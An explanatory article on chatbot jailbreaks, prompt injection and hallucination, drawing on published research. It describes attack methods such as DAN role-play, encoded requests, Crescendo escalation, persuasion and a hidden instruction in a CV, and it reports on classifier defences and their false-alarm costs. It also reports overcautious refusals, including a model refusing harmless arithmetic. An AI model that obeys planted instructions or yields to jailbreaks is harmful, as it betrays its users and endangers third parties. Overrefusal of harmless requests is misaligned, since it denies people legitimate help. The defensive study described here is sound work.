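# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination in deployed chatbots

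## What deployed chatbots are and how they go wrong

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary written language. The chatbots in wide use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company that trains the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is its developer. Many businesses, called operators, use a developer's model in their own products, such as a chatbot on an airline's help page.

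Three kinds of failure have persisted in deployed chatbots since ChatGPT's release, and all three result from how chatbots are built. In a jailbreak, a user persuades a chatbot to break its rules. In prompt injection, someone plants text that the model follows as if it came from a person with authority over it. In hallucination, a chatbot states false things as confidently as true ones.

### One question, from the screen to the answer

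OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the input format of its gpt-oss models, shows everything the model receives when a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The user's question comes third, after two other messages. The first, the system message, identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the current date and the date at which its knowledge ends, and sets how much reasoning it should do. The second contains the operator's instructions (in this example, to use a friendly tone) and a list of tools, including one that looks up the weather. OpenAI calls this the "developer" message, though most people know such standing instructions as the system prompt. Users do not normally see it.

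The model has no weather data of its own. It first writes a short note reasoning that it needs the weather tool, then a request to that tool in a fixed format, including the city's name. Ordinary software around the model recognises the format, runs the lookup and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the end of the text. The model then processes everything again as one unbroken string: system message, operator's instructions, question, reasoning, request and result. After that, it writes the reply that appears on the user's screen.

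That string fills the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it writes an answer. In a longer conversation, the window also holds the earlier questions and replies, and in a chatbot that searches the web, it holds passages from the pages found. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) adds to this list memory files, which carry notes from one session to the next. The window has a fixed size, so as it fills up, the software compresses or drops older messages.

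The model generates text one token at a time. Software first cuts the string into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model passes the whole sequence through its network once and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the string, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. With the lookup result in the window, "sunny" will score far higher than "snowing" as the next word after "In San Francisco it is". No step between one token and the next checks the sentence so far. Many newer models write out reasoning before they answer, which often helps, but they also produce that reasoning one token at a time.

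Many deployed chatbots also have classifiers around the model. These are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block those they classify as harmful. *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide to jailbreaks, describes classifiers at Anthropic that examine both the user's prompt and the model's answer. OpenAI is developing another kind, which monitors signals inside the model while it writes and can cut an answer short or block a request to a tool. None of these classifiers would flag or block the weather question.

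### One stream for instructions and data

The model receives the weather example as a single run of tokens, whereas a person reading it in print would see at once which lines are orders and which are information. Special tokens mark the start and end of each message, and each message is labeled with a role, such as system, user or tool. The harmony guide ranks these roles for cases where instructions conflict, with the system message at the top and tool results at the bottom. OpenAI describes a general policy of this kind, the Chain of Command, which gives a level of authority to instructions from the company itself, from operators and from users. A command in a web page that the model has fetched should therefore have no authority against the user's wishes.

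Role labels are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the text, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured the internal activity of several models and found that a passage's style affected which role the models assigned to it more than its label did.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) describes the problem formally. The model's input is *s*‖*u*, the trusted instructions *s* followed by the untrusted text *u*. A single function *E* first turns each token into a list of numbers, based only on the token itself and not on where it came from. The word "delete" therefore becomes the same list of numbers whether an operator put it in the system prompt or a stranger put it on a web page. The model can still pick up clues about the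 source from the word's position and the labels around it, so labels help, but they don't guarantee that the model will identify the source correctly.

Engineers have largely solved SQL injection, a similar problem in older software that dates from the 1990s. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. The fix is to send the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so that it can never execute the text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models allow no such fix, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions. In his view, attempts to mark the difference don't change this, and it is quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.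 *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is a little more hopeful. It treats separators, role labels and written warnings as good practice that falls short of a hard security boundary, and lists several designs for a stronger one, all still at the research stage.

### Likely text, which need not be true

The text from which a model first learns also has no labels marking statements as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The model learns patterns from examples of fluent language. Where the truth follows a pattern, the likely continuation is usually right, so large models seldom misspell a word or leave a bracket unclosed. A little-known person's date of birth follows no pattern, but a date nearly always comes after the words "she was born on", so the model tends to produce one whether or not its training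 text ever contained the right date.

The weather answer was correct because a tool had put the reading into the context window. Without the tool, the model could have written an equally fluent sentence about sunshine in San Francisco, and the reader could not have told from the sentence that it wasn't based on a measurement. Developers train their models further to reduce such errors, but this has only partly worked because many of the tests they use to compare models give a lucky guess a higher score than an admission of ignorance.

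### Jailbreak, prompt injection and hallucination

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a chatbot to do what its safeguards should prevent. Safeguards are the measures that keep a chatbot from producing harmful output: classifiers, bans on abusive accounts and, most importantly, safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. That training cannot cover every way of wording a request, and Kumari describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between a model's tendency to follow instructions and the requirement that it refuse some of them.

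Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The applicant doesn't access the recruiter's system directly, but writes a document that the system will read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

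A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. It needs no attacker.

| Failure | Who causes it | Who bears the harm | A dated example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user, on purpose | Mostly other people, if the output helps someone to hurt them | Crescendo, a run of harmless-looking questions that ends in forbidden content, which Microsoft described in 2024 according to Kumari |
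| Prompt injection | Whoever wrote the planted text, often an outsider | The user or operator whose chatbot obeys it | A 2025 demonstration, which Ye and colleagues cite, that an email invitation could expose a person's location and data |
| Hallucination | Nobody on purpose | Whoever relies on the answer, or is the subject of it | Three different wrong titles for one researcher's dissertation, which OpenAI got from a popular chatbot and reported in 2025 |

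Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* classifies getting a chatbot to ignore its guardrails as prompt injection, even when the user does it, which many others would call a jailbreak. IBM's example is Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. Liu was the user, as in a jailbreak, but he overrode the operator's wish to keep its instructions private, and the output hurt nobody. Ye and colleagues classify a jailbreak as prompt injection too if the user's message poses as something with more authority, such as a system prompt, but not if it only persuades the chatbot or disguises the request.

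A jailbreak gets a model to break a rule about what it may do for anyone. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions from someone who has no authority to give them, and the resulting act can be ordinary. Users ask chatbots to email files every day, but the same act is an attack when the request comes from a stranger's web page. A filter that looks only for harmful content can miss this attack because emailing a file breaks no rule about content.

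### Why rare failures are common

In November 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). On 6 October 2025 he announced more than 800 million (OpenAI, 2025; Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026. That figure may cover all of OpenAI's products, because the recap refers to "collective" weekly users, but Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Altman gave the same number on stage for ChatGPT alone. Either way, the audience grew about twelvefold in under three years.

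The number of failures a chatbot produces depends more on how many messages it handles than on how many people use it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had taken up the chatbot. The United Nations University's summary of that study, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts the traffic in mid-2025 at over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a million messages occurs about 2,500 times a day, or once every 35 seconds. About 24% of use was for seeking information. If one in a hundred of those messages drew a false answer (a rate chosen only for the arithmetic), people would receive about six million false answers a day from ChatGPT alone.

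Testing before release will not reliably find rare failures. A developer that tries 10,000 typical prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure.

Attackers can also retry failed prompts. Software draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If each attempt works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each attempt therefore has a 63% chance of working at least once in a thousand attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may notice the failures and ban the account. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can share it with others, who then need fewer attempts.

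### Search, memory and the power to act

In late 2022, ChatGPT took typed text from its user and returned text. A jailbreak produced harmful text, a hallucination was a wrong answer on a screen, and outsiders had little chance to plant instructions unless the user pasted them in. Since 2023, developers have added features that change all of this.

Search helps prevent invented answers, as the weather example shows. OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. But search also gives anyone who can publish a web page a way to put text into the model's context window. With memory, a false statement or planted instruction that gets into the notes a chatbot keeps between sessions can reappear in later, unrelated conversations.

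The ability to act has increased the risks most. Whether a chatbot is fetching a weather report, sending an email or deleting a file, the model writes a request in the right format and the software around it carries the request out. David C advises designers of systems that can act to assume the worst case, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. Kumari similarly says that the consequences of a jailbreak depend on what the model can reach, such as customer records or company software. Hallucinations can also do more harm, because a reader may catch an invented account number in a chat, but in a payment request it can take effect before anyone has read it.

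In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes them as persistent agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. The result of each step goes back into the context window, so a false statement or a stranger's instruction that enters early can affect every later step, often while nobody is watching.

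## How jailbreaks get chatbots to break their rules

A language model gets most of its abilities in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Later safety training changes how the model is likely to respond to requests, but it doesn't erase what the model learned earlier. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a house can often still do so if a prompt makes the refusal unlikely.

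In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. They tested these ideas by trying 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main test set was 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses).

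### Competing objectives

Training rewards a chatbot for writing likely text, for following instructions and for staying safe. For most requests, one answer does all three. A jailbreak makes these goals conflict by wording a harmful request so that refusing would mean writing unlikely text or disobeying an instruction that looks harmless.

One attack that Wei and colleagues tested tells the model to begin its answer with enthusiastic agreement. The instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In the text it first learned from, people who begin this way hardly ever go on to refuse, so the most likely continuation is an answer to the request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests with this attack, and to 6% when the researchers replaced the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting.

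The conflict is already present in what the training optimises. In the method behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, training maximises roughly

*reward* − β × *drift* + γ × *fit*

The reward is higher for answers people prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Drift measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, and fit measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. β and γ set how much drift and fit count, respectively. Even during safety training, a refusal therefore carries a penalty where ordinary text would never contain one. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would have the same problem, and that developers might have to build human values into the first stage of training to fix it.

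### Mismatched generalisation

Safety training uses far fewer examples, and less varied ones, than the first stage of training. A model may have learned a rare language, a cipher or a file format from the web, while the harmful requests in its safety training were probably nearly all in plain prose. The model can then understand a harmful request in one of those other forms but has not been trained to refuse it.

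A more capable model can be easier to jailbreak. When Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a standard computer encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of them and harmful answers to 3%. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%. The researchers argued that safety measures must be as capable as the model they protect, because a simpler filter can't flag a message it can't read.

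Combinations of methods worked best. When the researchers sent the 32 requests without any jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude v1.3 answered none. With the strongest combination, GPT-4 answered 94% and Claude v1.3 answered 81%, and at least one method worked for every request on each model. Results were similar on another 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks. They counted any reply on the forbidden topic as a success and did not score its accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much an attacker would have learned.

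Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play. The model refused every role-play jailbreak in the study, and even a harmless request presented as the same kind of role-play, but other jailbreak methods still worked.

Wei and colleagues could see only the commercial models' outputs, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers newer evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks. The idea is that a model may resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them. But combining techniques can also add to the pressure against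 refusing, so this kind of test doesn't cleanly separate the two causes.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined where in an answer safety training makes a difference. They used small versions of two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and compared each with the same model before safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and calculated for every position *k* in the answer

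*D*( π_trained(· | *x*, *y*₍<*k*₎) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₍<*k*₎) )

Here *x* is the request, *y*₍<*k*₎ is the answer before token *k*, and π is the probabilities a model gives to each possible next token. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the one without safety training would have.

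Two further experiments support this reading. The Llama model without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but when the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal for it to continue, the figure fell as low as 2%. For Gemma, it fell from 85% to 1%. So even a model without safety training can look safe if its answer starts with a refusal. In the second experiment, the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models, and the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew longer.

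Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to the examples used in training. People who write sample answers for a developer don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In later training, the model learns from scores on its own answers. If these nearly always open with a refusal, the model is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

This helps explain why dictating the opening words of the chatbot's reply works. It also partly explains why retrying a prompt can work. If most of the protection lies in the first few tokens, randomly sampling the wrong ones once can be enough to bypass it.

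As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made them more resistant to several common attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision that controls the rest of the answer. The effect of training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The protection still comes early, but it no longer depends on a stock refusal phrase. *ShallowDefend* describes current models as shallow based on the 2024 work, so it doesn't establish how shallow the largest commercial models are now.

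### What happens inside the model

Before a model writes anything, it turns the prompt into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) recorded these numbers in eight small open models for both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. They used a statistical method to reduce the numbers to a few recurring patterns, and found that the two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate groups. A jailbreak can therefore be detected from these numbers even when the model goes on to answer it.

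The researchers then tried to use the mark as a defence. They took a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training deliberately disabled and skipped the layers where the jailbreak signal was strongest. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of ordinary prompts.

Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer where the two kinds of prompt look different may not be the layer that causes the harmful answer. Some of their eight models had no safety training, yet the patterns were similar across models. Part of the difference may therefore come from how people write jailbreaks, with long instructions and invented characters, and have little to do with why a refusal fails.

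### The main classes of attack

Most jailbreaks use role-play, a false account of purpose, disguise, gradual escalation or automated search, and many combine several of these. They seldom need special access. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compares 34 published methods, and all but six work for someone who can only send prompts and read the replies.

In role-play, the user asks the chatbot to answer as a character who has no rules. The best-known character is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, an unrestricted AI that users asked ChatGPT to play. Role-play mainly exploits competing objectives, because the chatbot has been instructed to stay in character and a refusal would break character. In Wei and colleagues' tests, a popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4.

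Some users falsely present a harmful request as research, teaching or authorised work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classifies this under competing objectives too, because the claimed purpose gives the model more reason to help. Developers can't simply train models to distrust such claims, because many are true and the model usually can't check them. They also can't simply ban words associated with dangerous subjects. Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, a Croatian news report on jailbreaking, points out that the same words come up in chemistry, medicine, history and journalism.

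Disguise exploits mismatched generalisation by changing the form of a request but keeping its meaning, for example by putting it into code, another language or an unusual style. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by rewriting requests as poetry.

Gradual escalation, as in Crescendo, spreads a request over several turns. Wei and colleagues left such conversations as an open question, so linking them to the causes they proposed is partly guesswork. Competing objectives seems to fit best, because a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation of a conversation that has gone smoothly. Shallow safety training may also contribute, since the earlier replies stay in the context window and work much like a long, agreeable opening.

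In automated search, a program, often a second language model, writes many versions of a prompt and keeps those that bring the target closer to answering. If the program can also read the target's internal scores, it can simply look for prompts that make the target more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Qi and colleagues argue that this is enough because safety training is shallow. Mismatched generalisation probably also contributes, since a search can find strings of text that no person would write and that safety training is unlikely to have included.

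### Jailbreaks in the wild, 2022 to 2023

In ChatGPT's first year, people developed and traded jailbreaks largely in public. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared from December 2022 to December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. Users of these platforms had identified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

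The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of them shared only one jailbreak each. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for over 100 days, and the most active account posted 36 in 250 days.

Many jailbreaks were edited copies of others. Shen and colleagues compared the text of every pair of prompts and sorted similar ones into 131 groups, which they call "communities". Most were small and short-lived. The most widely spread group began with the "Do Anything Now" persona, which appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023 and reached other forums about a month later. Later groups added claims of special access, fictional worlds, or a second character who contradicted the first.

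Jailbreaks usually started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about 23 days later. One group of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and some users asked members not to share its prompts publicly, to avoid detection. But from September 2023, websites supplied over three quarters of the new jailbreaks.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and ran each combination five times, which made 107,250 samples. They tested six models. The attack success rate was the share of attempts judged to have got past the safeguards. Five of the prompts had a rate of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days.

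Some of the 13 subjects were barely off limits in practice, which inflates the averages. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying and 41% of all the questions. Illegal activity is a better test, because GPT-3.5 answered only 5% of those questions when the researchers asked them plainly. It answered 52% on average with a jailbreak, and all of them with the most effective one.

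Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, but they found no reliable link between length and success. They also found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts for role-playing games, so a filter based on subject matter would also flag many of those harmless prompts.

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5. The prompts' average success rate had been 0.69 on the March version and 0.67 on the June version, but it was 0.10 on the November version. About 71% of the prompts had success rates below 0.1, and the best prompt's rate fell from almost 1 to 0.48.

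OpenAI did not explain the change. The new version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside a blocked jailbreak, which suggests it was reacting to the jailbreak's wording rather than the harm in the request. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role-play looks similar. A defence like this stops known prompts but leaves the underlying causes in place, and Shen and colleagues found that modest rewording raised the best prompt's success rate again, to as much as 86%. Among 129 less popular jailbreaks, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

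### From personas to persuasion

Shen and colleagues' figures describe models that OpenAI has long since replaced. The DAN group had stopped spreading by the end of October 2023, possibly because of repeated patches. Dnevnik.hr reports that developers have since closed the most obvious loopholes, and many now run classifiers alongside the model. Copied prompts are also easy for such measures to catch. Xu and colleagues note that attacks built on fixed human designs tend to repeat the same structures, which makes them easier to detect.

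Newer attacks rely more on conversation. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on chatbots. They used seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. In their first study, reported by Fortune (2025), they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a legal drug. The model was susceptible to the techniques.

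That model was small and did not reason before answering, so the result might not have applied to newer ones. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, repeated the work more rigorously on three models that do reason first: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion again raised compliance. All three are lighter than their developers' strongest models, so the study doesn't show how much persuasion affects those.

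The researchers call this behaviour "parahuman", meaning that the models respond to social pressure as people do. A model could do this without having feelings. In human writing, people often agree after an appeal from an expert or a friend, and a model that has learned to continue such writing could reproduce the pattern. This is a practical problem for developers because persuasion uses ordinary language. Dolan (2026) points out in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that someone with bad intentions could use it without advanced technical skills, and Meincke made much the same point to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

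### Who jailbreaks chatbots, and why

Many early jailbreakers were probably just curious. Dnevnik.hr describes the first attempts as internet entertainment. Consistent with this, a large share of the accounts in Shen and colleagues' data posted only one jailbreak. Much of the discussion under the posts was about whether the prompts worked.

Protest is harder to document as a motive for jailbreaking. The DAN prompts describe an AI that has broken free of OpenAI's rules, and Shen and colleagues named another group "Anarchy" because its prompts sought unethical or amoral answers. Some people who shared these prompts may well have objected to the rules, but a jailbreak's wording is poor evidence of its writer's opinions, because people also copied whatever worked.

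Researchers and security companies jailbreak chatbots to find weaknesses before others do. Wei and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about their results before publishing, and withheld the prompts for their strongest attacks. Staff at Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, got Claude to produce prohibited material by manipulating it in conversation. According to Dnevnik.hr, Mindgard's chief executive compares the work to an interrogator's study of a suspect, because his researchers look for the models that give way most easily to flattery, pressure or persistence.

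Some users have criminal or extremist aims. The Indian Express reports that counterterrorism researchers were watching far-right extremists discuss ways to evade moderation with AI content as early as 2023. More direct evidence comes from the security group Cisco Talos, which in August 2026 published an analysis of prompts recovered from attackers' computers. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* reports that Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, the attackers claimed to have permission and the model complied. Convective has an interest in the subject because it builds guardrails for businesses, and attackers whose computers investigators can search may be less careful than others. Still, the prompts suggest that lying about one's purpose, which takes almost no skill, often works.

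The most effective jailbreaks may not appear in any public collection. According to The Indian Express, some people who find a new one keep it secret so they can use it before AI companies close the loophole.

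## Safeguards against jailbreaks and their cost to ordinary users

Safety training leaves gaps, so developers of the most capable chatbots put further safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, calls this "defense in depth" and says that no single layer is perfect. Each layer also blocks some users who mean no harm, which limits how much a developer can filter.

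### Four layers

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. It can block an openly harmful request, and developers also train it to block prompts that try to set up a code between user and model. But because it checks only the prompt, it can miss a request whose purpose becomes clear only from the answer.

The next layer is the model's own safety training. It covers many more subjects than classifiers usually do and needs no second model, but it has the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. To reduce them, some developers train models to reason about the safety rules before answering. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the rules and works out which ones apply. A refusal then depends on more than the first few tokens of the answer, and the model may decode a disguised request while reasoning about it. But persuasion still worked on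 the three reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop the response partway. It can catch a dangerous answer whichever jailbreak produced it. It is weaker when the answer itself is disguised, or when a user collects harmless-looking pieces and combines them later.

Account monitoring comes last, usually after the conversation is over. Staff and software look for patterns across many conversations, such as one account trying hundreds of versions of the same request, and the developer can ban the account. Monitoring can't undo the first successful jailbreak, and a banned user may return under another name. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would store all traffic on its most capable models, including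 traffic from business customers, for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured what three of these layers add. They took a random tenth of the prompts testers had written to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The success rate was about 16% on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because testers had altered many questions so much that even an unrestricted model no longer gave the harmful answer. Determined attackers wrote all these prompts, so the small gain from safety training doesn't mean it does little against plain harmful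 requests.

### How written rules become a classifier

The classifiers in that test were Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules, written in ordinary language, for what the classifiers should allow and block. In the rules on chemical weapons, allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and blocked topics include buying or purifying restricted chemicals.

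A language model not trained to refuse then writes many requests under each heading, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, and a further model invents new attacks. The researchers add harmless material collected from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it. When the rules change, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The allowed list matters as much as the blocked one because, without it, the classifiers would tend to flag any mention of chemistry.

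The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished. After each token, it estimates the probability *p* that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimises

λ × *language error* + Σₖ *error*( *y*, *p*ₖ ), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*

Here *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ₖ is the classifier's estimate of *y* after token *k*. The penalty applies at every position, so the classifier learns to flag harmful answers early. The language error measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of this error. In use, the software stops the answer as soon as *p*ₖ passes a threshold.

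### The 2025 tests

Sharma's team tested two systems, and the best-known figures don't all come from the same one. Human testers attacked one of them, an early prototype. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of security flaws, and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. It gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most harmful requests in a category. The researchers estimate that the testers spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours trying.

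None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unrestricted model's, the most successful tester got answers to six questions across all reports combined. One report initially appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the staff traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

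Partial answers are less useful to an attacker than they may appear. If making a weapon takes *n* steps and a jailbreak gets a detailed answer to each with probability 0.6, the chance of getting all *n* answers is 0.6ⁿ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. Sharma and colleagues offer a model of this kind only as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

But the prototype refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made the chatbot close to useless. The researchers therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless requests and rules about chemical weapons only. In automated tests using jailbreak methods not included in its training, the success rate fell from 86% with safety training alone to under 5%. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and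 running the chatbot took 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this second system.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers later found universal jailbreaks for classifiers of this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious vulnerabilities from 695,000 test prompts. Four of them worked on all eight target questions and took testers an average of 27 hours to find. Many of the attacks relied on each classifier judging only one side of the conversation. These attacks also made the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

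To fix this, the researchers replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the prompt. It had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per test prompt but needed about 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they split the work into two stages. The first stage uses numbers that the model already computes while it writes, the same kind of internal signal in which Kadali and Papalexakis found traces of jailbreaks. A simple formula, called a linear probe, turns these numbers into a score with almost no extra computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Because a false alarm in the first stage leads to a closer look instead of a refusal, the researchers could make that stage very sensitive.

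The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that ran alongside the live service. It needed about a fortieth of the computing of the single classifier, or roughly a twenty-seventh of the older pair's. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, paid testers had also found no such jailbreak for an intermediate version, and experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools.

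### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Harmful conversations are so rare that even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can stop far more innocent conversations than harmful ones. If ten conversations in every million are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest will stop nine or ten harmful conversations and about 4,000 innocent ones in every million.

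In general, if a share *h* of conversations is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the harmful share of everything it stops is

*hc* / ( *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f* )

When *h* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. Only the rate of false alarms changes in the table below, with the same ten harmful conversations and the same 95% throughout.

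| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations stopped, per million | Harmful share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, like the 2025 prototype | About 440,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 0.4%, like the second 2025 system | About 4,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 0.05%, like the 2026 successor | About 500 | 1 in 54 |

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. In the example, a lower threshold could at best catch the remaining half a conversation per million. If it also doubled the false alarms, it would block 4,000 more innocent people. That could be justified if the missed conversation might lead to an epidemic, but clearly not if it might lead only to a rude poem. Sharma and colleagues first set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, then caught as many jailbreaks as they could without exceeding it.

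At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, flagging 0.4% of them would have interrupted people ten million times a day.

### Why filters cover narrow subjects

Each subject a developer adds to a filter brings more false alarms. When Sharma's team used the improved method with rules about all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, several times the increase they saw with chemical weapons alone. The false alarms also affect some users more than others. Even the chemical-weapons system refused noticeably more questions from people who asked about chemistry.

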